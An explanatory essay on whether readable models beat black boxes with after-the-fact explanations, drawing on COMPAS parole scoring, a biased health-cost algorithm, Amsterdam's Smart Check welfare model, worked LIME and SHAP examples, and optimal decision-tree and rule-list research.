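In 2016 a parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in upstate New York with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. Rebecca Wexler attributes the decision to a high COMPAS score in an article that the AI Incident Database reposted. Rodríguez then found that one of the inputs to his score was wrong. Without the model's weights, he could not show the board how much the error mattered, and he went to his next hearing with the same score.

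With a published scoring system, a reader can check in a minute whether correcting a disputed answer would change a prisoner's risk category. If the prisoner has 7 points, "high risk" starts at 6, and the disputed answer is worth 2, correcting it lowers the total to 5 and changes the category. If the answer is worth 1, the total falls to 6 and the prisoner is still high risk, so the prisoner would have to contest something else to change the category.

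Rodríguez knew the entry was wrong because it was about him, not because he could read a formula. With a public formula, he could have worked out whether the mistake was worth contesting. Publishing a formula doesn't prevent mistakes, though. Wrong criminal-history data have led to wrong scores from published formulas too, and in at least one case a man released on bail after such an error committed a murder.

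He might have been refused parole even with a corrected score. In *Toward a Fairer Parole Process*, Heller, Green and colleagues (2021) studied transcripts of New York parole interviews and found that commissioners refused parole to some people with low COMPAS scores.

### Predicting the wrong thing

A model can be correct in every term and still predict the wrong quantity. American health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score at a large academic hospital, with data on 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the programme.

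At that cut-off, the Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and the white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be considerably sicker to get the same score. The product did not use race as an input. Its makers had trained it to predict each patient's costs in the following year, and at the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care, such as transport and work, and to Black patients trusting the health system less or being treated worse by it.

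Suppose two patients have the same four illnesses. One sees specialists regularly and will cost $9,000 to treat next year, while the other has trouble getting to the clinic and will cost $7,200. A model that predicts cost perfectly ranks the first patient higher. A doctor could read the model's whole formula and find that older people, people with diabetes and people with kidney failure get higher scores, as they should.

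The asthma rule had a similar origin. The model predicted the risk of death under the care that patients had received, but doctors wanted to know the risk at home. That mismatch appeared as a single absurd line because it was concentrated in one recorded illness about which doctors had firm expectations. The gap between cost and need is spread across many inputs and varies with race, which was not an input, so there may be no absurd line to find. A careful reader could still ask what the score stands for, which matters more in this case than all the weights. That question can be answered just as easily for a black box, provided its makers disclose what they trained it on.

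Testing against cost also missed the fault. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, and an industry evaluation of the ten most widely used products had judged the products by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with illness instead of cost. They then trained three models in the same way, each on a different target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

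The manufacturer confirmed the bias across more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost and health. The new target cut the bias by 84% according to HealthExec, and by 86% according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*.

### Faults in the data, and inputs that stand in for others

Mistakes in collecting data can be even harder to see in a model. ProPublica published the records behind its COMPAS investigation, and many researchers have since trained and tested models on them. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that, in the files for studying reoffending within two years, ProPublica applied a cut-off date to people who had not reoffended but not to those who had. The files therefore contained too many reoffenders, 45.1% instead of 36.2%. The main effect on an additive model fitted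 to them would be too large a constant, and nobody can tell from a constant what it should have been. A plot of the number of defendants screened on each date revealed the error. The usual tests would not have exposed it, because it had little effect on overall accuracy or on the rates of false alarms.

With proxies, a reader gets half of the information. In an additive model, the average difference in log-odds between two groups A and B is

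sum over all terms of (average of the term in A − average of the term in B)

The curve shows how much each value of an input adds to the score, but a group's average score also depends on how many of its members have each value. Suppose a welfare model adds 0.5 to the score of anyone who has recently moved house. If 40% of migrants and 10% of other applicants have moved, this term raises the average score of migrants by 0.15 more than that of other applicants. If both groups had moved equally often, the same curve would produce no difference between them.

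Some proxies are obvious from their names. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, analysed a model that Rotterdam used to flag welfare recipients for fraud investigations. Its 315 inputs included age, gender and language skills. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue that examining these categories alongside the history of Dutch welfare could have revealed the model's biases before the city used it. That seems right for language skills, and it requires only the list of inputs, not a readable formula. The same scrutiny is much less likely to identify an input such as a recent move as a proxy.

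### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. The city wanted fewer investigations, more of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. It assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, and gave journalists the code and documentation with little resistance. Lighthouse Reports published the results with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw in 2025, and most of what follows comes from its methodology, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

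Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine with only 15 inputs. None was a characteristic that discrimination law protects, such as gender or ethnicity, though the designers knew that some might act as proxies for one. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home.

The training data came from past investigations, and staff had labelled more than half of those cases "investigation worthy". The city's ordinary process flagged about 7% of the people it dealt with. To illustrate the effect of that difference, suppose a hypothetical model flags 80% of the applications that deserve investigation and 30% of those that don't. If half of 1,000 applications deserve it, 400 flags are right and 150 are wrong. If 7% deserve it, 56 are right and 279 are wrong. The share of wrong flags rises from 27% to 83%,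 although the model's curves are unchanged.

The labels had a problem of their own, because the city admitted that staff had to use subjective judgement in applying them.

The figures for the original model compare applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
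| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three rows favour Dutch applicants and the last favours non-Dutch applicants, because the labels marked about 47% of Dutch applicants and 60% of non-Dutch applicants as worth investigating (the second row divided by the third). When groups differ in this way, an imperfect model generally can't be equal on every measure. If caseworkers had been too quick to suspect non-Dutch applicants, part of the 60% would reflect that bias, and none of the four measures would reveal it.

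Amsterdam decided to equalise the second row, so that needless investigations would fall equally on each group. It ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. These disparities were worse than the caseworkers'.

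Deleting or redrawing one curve, as in the asthma case, would not obviously have helped here, because the gap might be spread over many of the 15 inputs. The city instead reweighted the training data. Among the applications worth investigating, it gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals, and it did the reverse among the other applications. After retraining, the model wrongly flagged applications from the two groups almost equally often. Other gaps remained, and the one between full-time parents and everyone else grew.

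From June to August 2023, the city used the new model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. The bias reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men. The number of investigations mostly rose, and they were hardly any better at finding problems than those under the old process. In November the city announced that it would shelve Smart Check.

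Lighthouse Reports thinks the excess flags came from too low a threshold, which the city could have raised. It has no simple explanation for the reversal. Nobody could have predicted the reversal by studying the 15 curves in May, because it depended on who applied that summer and how investigators judged them. At every stage, a count of wrong flags in each group exposed the bias, and the city could have made the same count for a black box.

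The evidence has gaps. Privacy law kept individual records from the journalists, so the city ran their tests and returned totals. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. Developers may have found and fixed other faults by reading the model, without anyone writing about them. Still, the case suggests that readability does not guarantee a fair model, because a careful city using a small model should have been one of the easier cases.

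Some people objected to more than the details. The journalists' story, republished by the Pulitzer Center, describes how Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, nearly fell out of his chair in February 2023 when he saw the plan to score every applicant for potential fraud. Reading a model's curves cannot settle whether a city should score applicants this way at all.

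### Which check finds which fault

In the table, outcome testing means comparing a model's outputs with what happened to people, overall and by group. A data audit means examining where the records, labels and inputs came from. "Reading" means that an expert examines the model attentively, though experiments suggest that this attention is far from certain.

| Fault | Example | Reading the model | Outcome testing | Data audit |
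|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in the wrong direction | Asthma lowers risk | Yes | No, if test patients got the same care | Raises the suspicion but may not name the group |
| Effect in the right direction but too small | Asthma raises risk only slightly | Unlikely | No, for the same reason | Raises the suspicion |
| Misleading codes for missing values | Heart rate of zero | Often, as an odd curve | Unlikely | Yes |
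| Wrong entry for one person | Rodríguez's parole file | Shows whether the error matters | No | Yes, if someone checks that person's file |
| Badly chosen target | Cost in place of need | Only by asking what the score stands for | Yes, against need but not against cost | Yes |
| Unrepresentative data | Half of training cases "worthy", against 7% flagged in practice | No | Yes, on a typical sample | Yes |
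| Biased labels | Caseworkers too quick to suspect one group | Unlikely | No, if the same people judge the outcomes | Yes, if others relabel a sample |
| Proxy for a protected group | Former address, recent move | Shows the input and its weight | Shows the gap but not the cause | Shows how the input differs between groups |
| Effect that appears only in use | Smart Check's reversed bias | No | Yes, in a live trial | Not beforehand |

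## Explaining or testing a black box instead of reading the model

A bank with an unreadable mortgage model can keep the model and add a second program that gives a reason for every refusal. Or it can measure how the model's decisions turn out without examining how it works. If either approach protects applicants as well as reading a decision tree would, the case for readable models is much weaker.

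### Rudin's case against explanations

Rudin argues that an explanation that doesn't replace a black box must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the black box in every possible case, it would be the same model in a form people can follow, and a bank could throw the black box away. An explanation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a loan officer who can't trust the explanation can't trust the black box either. The bank also has to troubleshoot two systems instead of one.

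Both programs give an output for every applicant, so the officer can see the 10% of cases where they differ and ignore the explanation. The more serious problem is when they agree, because an explanation can reproduce a black box's outputs from different inputs. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in her data, so a second model could match most of the predictions with a rule that people will be arrested because they are black. That rule would misdescribe how the first model works, and comparing outputs would not reveal the mistake. She thinks ProPublica made roughly this error when it approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

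An explanation can also be accurate but leave out too much. A saliency map colours the parts of a picture that most affected a network's output. Rudin reproduces two nearly identical maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute".

Her opening argument overlooks explanations that are partial but true. "The model refuses everyone whose debt payments exceed 60% of income" could be exactly right about a network without describing the rest of its behavior. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes methods that search for such explanations by looking for the smallest sets of facts that guarantee an output whatever the other facts are. The most popular tools, LIME and SHAP, instead give each input a number.

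### How LIME and SHAP produce an explanation

Suppose a hospital has a black box that predicts how many days longer than usual a patient will stay. It uses two yes-or-no facts, whether the patient is in a rehabilitation programme and whether the patient is confused. Its hidden rule is short:

- In the programme: 1 day longer
- Not in the programme, confused: 1.5 days longer
- Not in the programme, not confused: 0.5 days shorter

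The hospital is hypothetical, but the numbers come from an example by Létoffé and colleagues. The output to be explained is 1, because the patient is in the programme and confused.

LIME invents variations on the patient and gets the black box's output for each. It gives more weight to the variations that most resemble the patient, then fits a simple formula to the results, usually a linear one. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. Here only four kinds of patient are possible. If LIME weights them equally, the best formula is

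extra days = 0.5 × programme + 1.0 × confused

Now suppose that every fact that differs from the real patient cuts a variation's weight to a ninth. The formula becomes

extra days = 1.12 − 0.3 × programme + 0.2 × confused

The programme seemed to lengthen the stay and now seems to shorten it, although the arithmetic in both formulas is correct. The programme shortens the stay of confused patients by half a day and lengthens everyone else's by a day and a half, so the estimated effect depends on how much weight each group gets. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) accordingly lists the size of the neighbourhood among the choices that can spoil a LIME explanation.

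SHAP divides up the gap between this patient's output and the average output. If the four kinds of patient are equally common, the average is 0.75, so the gap is 0.25. SHAP borrows a rule from game theory, the Shapley value, for sharing a joint payoff among players:

score of an input = average, over all orders of revealing the facts, of the change in the expected output when that input is revealed

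SHAP can reveal two facts in two orders. If it reveals the programme first, the expected output rises from 0.75 to 1, and revealing the confusion then changes nothing. If it reveals the confusion first, the expected output rises from 0.75 to 1.25, and revealing the programme then lowers it to 1. The programme's score is the average of +0.25 and −0.25, which is 0. The confusion's score is the average of 0 and +0.5, which is 0.25.

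| Explanation of the same output | In the programme | Confused |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, equal weights | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| LIME, similar patients favoured | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| SHAP | 0 | +0.25 |

Anyone who could read the rule would see that the patient's being in the programme settles the prediction and that the confusion is irrelevant. SHAP gives the deciding fact a score of zero and assigns the whole score to the irrelevant one. Létoffé and colleagues regard such cases as proof that SHAP can mislead, and they propose a corrected score. A defender could reply that SHAP correctly measures something else, namely how each fact shifts an expectation. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, list "zero means irrelevant" among the common misreadings of such scores, but a nurse looking at a bar chart of them has no obvious way to know that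 this is a misreading.

With 30 inputs there are over a billion sets of facts to consider, so SHAP programs usually estimate the scores from samples. A version called TreeSHAP computes them exactly for models that combine many decision trees. Even an exact calculation requires someone to choose whether the facts not yet revealed should vary independently or stay correlated with the known ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that the two choices can produce contradictory explanations when inputs are correlated, as age and account balance often are in credit scoring.

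### What happens when people rely on them

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided purely by race or gender, yet both tools produced harmless-looking explanations for them. The models were designed to deceive the tools, so the result matters most to a regulator who relies on explanations of a vendor's model. It doesn't show that the tools fail when nobody is trying to fool them.

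Other studies have found problems in ordinary use. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods. On a neural network trained on COMPAS data with only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was worse for news text. For images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, while two methods based on the network's gradients had a correlation of 0.001.

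Explanation methods that disagree may be measuring different things, so their disagreement does not show that any of them is wrong. But users who want to know which inputs mattered still have to choose between them. When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they chose, 86% of the answers were either arbitrary rules, such as preferring a favourite method, or admissions that they did not know.

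The same method can give different explanations for the same decision. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the model and the case fixed and reran SHAP, comparing the case with a different random sample of 100 past cases each time. In one example, a model refuses a loan with high confidence. The first run attributes the refusal to the amount requested, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. The second attributes it to savings, the current account and credit history. An applicant would ask for a smaller loan or start saving, depending on which explanation they believed.

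Part of this problem comes from using small samples to save computing time. On one credit dataset, Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on a single graphics processor to explain 9,000 cases, or roughly ten seconds each. A bank could take several minutes to explain a refusal and use a much larger sample, which earlier work found to improve stability.

More computation doesn't solve the problem of ranking correlated inputs by importance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose a bank records both income and tax paid. One training run may produce a model that relies on income, and another an equally accurate model that relies on tax. A ranking faithful to each model would put income first for one and tax first for the other. To stay the same for both, it would have to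 leave the two inputs tied. Retraining can also change which input a readable model relies on, but someone reading the model can see the change.

The most recent results are mixed. *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026) compared three models for diagnosing lung cancer from scans. Their predictions correlated above 0.99, but their LIME explanations correlated below 0.26. The paper concludes that the models relied on different parts of the image. That may be right, but the paper used only LIME, so some of the disagreement between explanations could be noise from LIME itself. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) is more reassuring. Grouping numerical inputs into bands changed the SHAP scores noticeably even where predictions hardly changed, but the top-ranked inputs stayed the same.

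Some methods also give much steadier explanations than others. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) scored explanations of one neural network for robustness, and DeepLIFT, which works backwards through the network's layers, scored 85%, compared with 18% for LIME and 14% for SHAP. A steady explanation can still be wrong. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) added a spurious input that was correlated with the output, and explanations then matched the inputs' true importance less closely across models and methods. If that holds generally, explanations get worse when there are spurious correlations in the data, which is when an inspector most needs them.

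### Explanations as leads

Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, think critics ask too much of these explanations, because human experts' explanations often don't match the process that produced their judgements either, and people rely on them anyway. They cite an experiment in which radiologists working with AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the system highlighted regions of the X-ray. Other user experiments are less encouraging. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), for example, explanations made analysts more confident without improving their performance.

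Bordt and colleagues treat an explanation as a statistic, like an average, that summarises something complicated and is useful if people know which question it answers. People can tell what "With $1,000 less debt you would have got the loan" answers, and anyone with access to the model can check it by changing the debt and running the model again. It is mostly unclear which question SHAP scores answer, and working with them takes training. Bordt and colleagues are largely critical of the field and argue that developers should measure fairness directly to find out whether a model is unfair, but they allow that explanations might help developers find out why.

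This seems the best use for such tools. A developer can test an explanation by changing the suspicious input and seeing what happens. If the explanation was wrong, the developer has lost little time. Someone who was refused a loan usually can't run that test and has to accept the explanation. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi, a computer scientist and prominent critic of explanations for individual patients, also wants people to use explanations to audit and monitor systems.

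An explanation can expose a blatant fault without being faithful in every detail, as an example from Rudin shows. Researchers noticed that a neural network for chest X-rays was using the word "portable" in the images, which identifies the type of machine and doesn't directly describe the patient's lungs. Rudin writes that the problem would have been noticed with an interpretable model "or even an explainable model".

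An explanation can reveal a spurious correlation that a model relies on, but it can't show that there are no others. Bordt and colleagues list the belief that explanations reliably detect spurious correlations as one of the field's errors, and cite experiments against it. If 500 explanations never mention addresses, an auditor has learned something about those 500 applicants, but the auditor can confirm that a three-question tree never uses addresses for any applicant by reading its questions.

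### Looking inside large networks

No one has a decision tree that can do the job of the largest neural networks, such as language models. Mechanistic interpretability instead tries to work out what the parts of a trained network do. One of its tools is the probe, a small model that tries to predict a concept, such as a patient's sex, from the network's internal values. Another is the sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses those values as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, in the hope that people can name them. Such work can answer specific questions. For example, Bordt and colleagues point to a 2024 finding that a single weighted combination of a language model's internal values, called a direction, governs whether the model refuses a request.

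Probing a network's internals reveals much less than reading a decision tree. A probe may find that a network stores the patient's sex even when the output doesn't depend on it, whereas each question in a tree is a step in the computation. Similarly, finding the activation direction behind refusals doesn't rule out some other mechanism that takes over on an unusual request. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attributes the difficulty to training, which rewards good predictions without tying them to variables that people can interpret. Probes and sparse autoencoders can succeed on such a network, but they aren't guaranteed to. The paper proposes building interpretability into language models from the start. Even if that works at scale, tracing one answer to the concepts behind it is closer to following one path through a tree than to reading the whole tree.

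### Testing a model as if it were a drug

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) share many of Rudin's doubts about explanations but draw a different conclusion. They think thorough validation, on a hospital's own patients and on patients elsewhere, is a more direct way to get what people hope explanations will provide. They warn against requiring models in clinical use to be explainable.

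The history of medicine strongly supports this view. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and the mechanism of lithium, a standard treatment for bipolar disorder, is still uncertain. Other treatments had a clear rationale but did great harm. Surgeons long removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer, on the plausible theory that this would stop the cancer returning, until trials showed that less drastic surgery worked as well. A readable model could be dangerous in the same way if its rules seem so plausible that a doctor doesn't ask for evidence.

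Supporters of validation can even argue that the asthma rule supports their view, since the mistake would have been to use the pneumonia models to send patients home, a decision for which nobody had tested them. Regulators approve drugs for particular conditions and could likewise approve models for particular decisions. Hospitals would then have needed a trial before using the pneumonia models to send anyone home, whether or not anybody had read the models.

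Testing a black box in a trial can require a very large number of patients if the model harms only a small group. Suppose a model doubles the death rate from 1% to 2% in a group that makes up 5% of patients. By a standard rule of thumb, a trial needs about 2,400 members of that group in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or about 95,000 patients in all. That is nearly seven times the size of the pneumonia project's first dataset. A trial that enrolled only the affected group would be far smaller, but someone would first have to suspect that the model harmed that group. In the pneumonia project, researchers could form that suspicion about patients with asthma by reading the rules, without sending any patient home.

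Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, argue that hospitals don't have to choose between validation and explanation. Hospitals should validate every model, and examining the models' reasoning can rule out implausible ones before a trial begins. They also think comparing models to drugs is a poor analogy, since medicine already requires specialist operators for complex equipment such as X-ray machines, partly because someone has to recognise when it is failing. Trials also often enrol unrepresentative patients and go out of date quickly.

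Rudin's article predates the one by Ghassemi and colleagues but partly answers it. A validated model can fail when conditions change, for instance when a hospital buys new X-ray equipment. People also often have to combine a model's output with information the model doesn't have. COMPAS, for example, ignores how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to account for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. A judge couldn't tell from evidence of the score's average accuracy whether it already accounts for the crime's seriousness. For this purpose, a published list of inputs would work nearly as well as a readable formula.

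### When testing is enough

Testing works best when results arrive quickly, for a fair sample of cases, under conditions that don't change much. Suppose a laboratory uses a network to look for leukaemia in blood slides, and technicians recheck a random 5% of the slides on the same day, whatever the network reported. The laboratory will soon have a good estimate of how often the network misses cases and raises false alarms, and it will notice within days if a new stain causes more errors. Reading the model might help the laboratory fix the problem faster, but would add little else.

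A mortgage lender has few of these advantages. It finds out whether the people it accepted repay, but not whether the people it refused would have. A test on past loans therefore can't count the applicants it wrongly refused. The lender could find out by accepting some applicants at random, but that costs money, and a court could hardly release prisoners at random for the same purpose.

Results can also come too late. If a lender needs two years to see whether a loan goes bad and refits its model every month, today's results come from a version it has replaced about two dozen times. Even if the lender keeps the same model, its borrowers may have changed. The delay is worse for rare harms, because a fault that affects one case in 10,000 may take years to cause enough failures for anyone to see a pattern.

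Reading a model shows which changes in its surroundings matter, but it does not detect drift, because the model looks the same after those changes occur. A hospital that replaces its oxygen monitors can look at its decision tree to see whether oxygen affects anyone's treatment, and at what cut-off. With a black box, it would have to run old and new readings through the model or wait for patient outcomes.

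## How much accuracy a readable model gives up

A hospital that picks a readable model to catch faults like the asthma rule could still harm more patients if that model makes more mistakes about everyone else. Leo Breiman, a statistician who helped create the greedy tree method CART, thought readable models were usually less accurate. In 2001 he gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction, and wrote that simple functions "do not make the most accurate predictors". Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, thinks he was generally wrong. In her view, he compared complicated models only with straight-line formulas and greedy trees, and left out the readable models in between.

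Defenders of readable models make three different claims: that these models never have to lose accuracy, that they lose little on tables with meaningful columns, such as age or missed payments, and that the loss is worth accepting. These claims need different evidence. One task on which every readable model is less accurate than the best unreadable one would refute the first claim, but a lender with 23 meaningful columns would learn very little from it. No benchmark can settle whether a loss is worth accepting, because that depends on how bad the different mistakes are.

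### Why many good models may include a simple one

Many data sets allow a large number of different models that are about equally accurate. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters describe the same crimes in entirely different ways. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it formally. Let F be a class of models, L(f) the share of past cases that model f gets wrong, and f̂ the model in F with the lowest L. The Rashomon set is

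R(F, ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + ε}

or every model in the class whose error is within a margin ε of the best. For the ward with ten patients, the best tree with two questions makes one mistake. Asking about age first and oxygen second gives a different tree with the same single mistake, so both trees belong to the set. The lone question about oxygen makes three mistakes, so it belongs if ε is 0.2 but not if ε is 0.1. (When a set has many members, a little new data can also tip the choice from one to another.)

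Semenova and colleagues argue that a large set of models that are all nearly as accurate as the best complicated model is likely to contain a simple one. Each model can be treated as a point, with models that give similar outputs close together. If the set contains a ball of radius δ, and every good complicated model has a simple one within δ of it, then the model at the centre of the ball has a simple neighbour inside the ball. That neighbour is therefore nearly as accurate as the best complicated model. If the set contains ten separate balls of this size, it contains at least ten simple models.

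The theorem depends mostly on the assumption that simple neighbours exist, and Semenova and colleagues accept that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice. "Simple" also means only that a model comes from a smaller class, and such a model may still be unreadable. One approximation result they cite replaces a smooth function of d inputs with N flat pieces, which is roughly what a tree does with its leaves. The guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). With ten inputs, halving that error takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many leaves, so the accurate tree that the theorem guarantees could be too large to read.

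They also tested the idea on 38 public data sets with five methods, ranging from logistic regression to ensembles of many trees. They sampled trees with seven levels of questions and estimated what fraction came within five percentage points of the best error. On the data sets where this fraction was largest, all five methods scored within about five points of one another, though even there only about one tree in 10³⁹ came that close to the best error. Practitioners can therefore run several standard methods, as Rudin and colleagues also recommend, and treat similar scores as a quick, rough sign that it is probably worth searching for a simple model. But five points is a wide margin in a parole decision, and the experiment doesn't show that the simple models lost no accuracy.

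### What noise has to do with it

Large Rashomon sets seem to come from noise, which here means that people with the same recorded facts have different outcomes. Suppose one model is wrong about 10% of cases and another about 14%, and chance then flips each outcome with probability ρ. A flip turns right answers into wrong ones and wrong answers into right ones, so an error rate of e becomes

e(1 − ρ) + (1 − e)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

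When ρ is 0.25, the two error rates become 30% and 32%. The gap has halved, so a margin of two points now includes the worse model.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that noisy data can also lead analysts to choose simpler models. Noise makes a model's accuracy on past cases a less reliable guide to its accuracy on new ones, especially for flexible models, which can fit random patterns in the data. An analyst who tests the model on held-out cases notices this and switches to smaller trees. The share of trees that perform close to the best is larger among small trees than among big ones. When the researchers flipped outcomes at random in four real data sets, the tree depth that did best on held-out cases fell. In a similar experiment on 12 data sets, the number of near-best trees rose on average as they added noise. They acknowledge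 that the evidence for this link is mostly experimental and that they lack tight mathematical bounds.

If they are right, readable models do well in criminal justice, medicine and lending for a reason. Whether somebody will be arrested in the next two years depends on things no file contains, such as whether they find a job. A more complicated model can't recover that information from the same data.

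### Searching all trees without building them

Even if an accurate small tree exists, an algorithm has to find it. GOSDT, which produced the smaller and more accurate tree in the comparison with CART, searches for such trees using branch and bound.

The ward's three yes-or-no facts allow 244 different trees if no path repeats a question. Suppose the program minimises a score equal to the share of mistakes plus λ = 0.12 for each leaf. The tree with two questions has three leaves and makes one mistake, so it scores 0.10 + 3 × 0.12 = 0.46. A tree with four leaves scores at least 4 × 0.12 = 0.48, even if it makes no mistakes. The program can therefore discard every tree with four or more leaves without building it, which leaves 16 trees: one with no questions, three with one question and twelve with two. Checking those 16 proves that no tree scores below 0.46.

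The same reasoning applies to unfinished trees. The program adds the loss of the finished branches to the lowest possible loss for the rest, and abandons the tree if the total is higher than the loss of the best complete tree found so far.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) introduced CORELS, a program that searches in this way through rule lists, which are if-then rules tried in order. One of its bounds uses noise in the data. If 60 of 100 people with identical records were rearrested and 40 were not, any model that uses only those records, including a neural network, gets at least 40 of them wrong. CORELS can count these errors before it builds any rules. Angelino and colleagues report that CORELS took 36 seconds on rearrest data. They estimate that trying every list of up to five rules would take nine hours, and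 every list of up to ten rules 21 million years.

Searching over trees takes much longer as inputs and levels are added. In *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) found that greedy choices do the most damage near the top of a tree and very little near the leaves. For a tree with five levels, their program SPLIT searches the top two levels fully while assuming greedy choices below them, then finds the best subtree for each branch. On a bicycle rental data set, SPLIT was almost as accurate as GOSDT and took about 10 seconds instead of about 1,000.

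Earlier work that Babbar and colleagues cite reports that greedy trees are, on average, one or two percentage points less accurate than optimal trees, and up to ten points less accurate on some data sets. Some of the accuracy that people thought they were giving up for readability was therefore lost because the search was greedy. Here, "optimal" means only the best score on past cases among trees of a limited size, usually after the program has reduced an input such as age to a few yes-or-no questions.

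### Rearrest, credit and seizures

CORELS produced one of the most widely cited examples of a simple model that matches a complicated one. From the records that ProPublica published for Broward County, Florida, it learned this list for predicting whether someone will be charged with a new crime within two years:

- If aged 18 to 20 and male: yes
- Otherwise, if aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences: yes
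- Otherwise, if more than three prior offences: yes
- Otherwise: no

In ten rounds of testing on 6,907 people, lists like this one were right 66.5% of the time. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, counting a medium or high score as a "yes".

Three short rules do as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 questions. This is weak evidence about complicated models, because COMPAS might itself be readable if its owner published it. Better evidence is that none of the standard methods tested on the same records, including random forests (ensembles of many trees), did significantly better than the rule list. None of these models is very accurate. Predicting that no one would reoffend would be right about 55% of the time in ProPublica's file, and 64% of the time with the corrected share of reoffenders. The rule lists also gave more false alarms for black defendants than for white ones, much as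 COMPAS did.

Credit provides a better comparison because the competing models were complicated. In 2018 FICO, the company behind the main American credit score, challenged researchers to predict and explain which homeowners would fall at least 90 days behind on a line of credit. It released about 10,000 applications with 23 inputs each. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes an additive model that sorts the inputs into ten groups, estimates risk from each group, and takes a weighted sum of the estimates. The model is also constrained so that, for example, a longer credit history never raises the estimated risk. The AUC in the table measures how reliably a model ranks defaulters above applicants who repaid.

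| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model in two layers | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Neural network with two layers | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Greedy tree (CART) | 71.2% | 0.771 |
| Short rule set | 71.1% | 0.621 |

The first four models are too close to rank, since accuracy varied by about two points between test rounds. The team's data preparation mattered more. For the first five models in the table, the team had divided inputs such as account age into bands. Without the bands, XGBoost fell to 70.9% and the neural network to 68.4%. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), which describes the original entry, likewise states that most methods perform almost equally well on data like these after a little work on the inputs.

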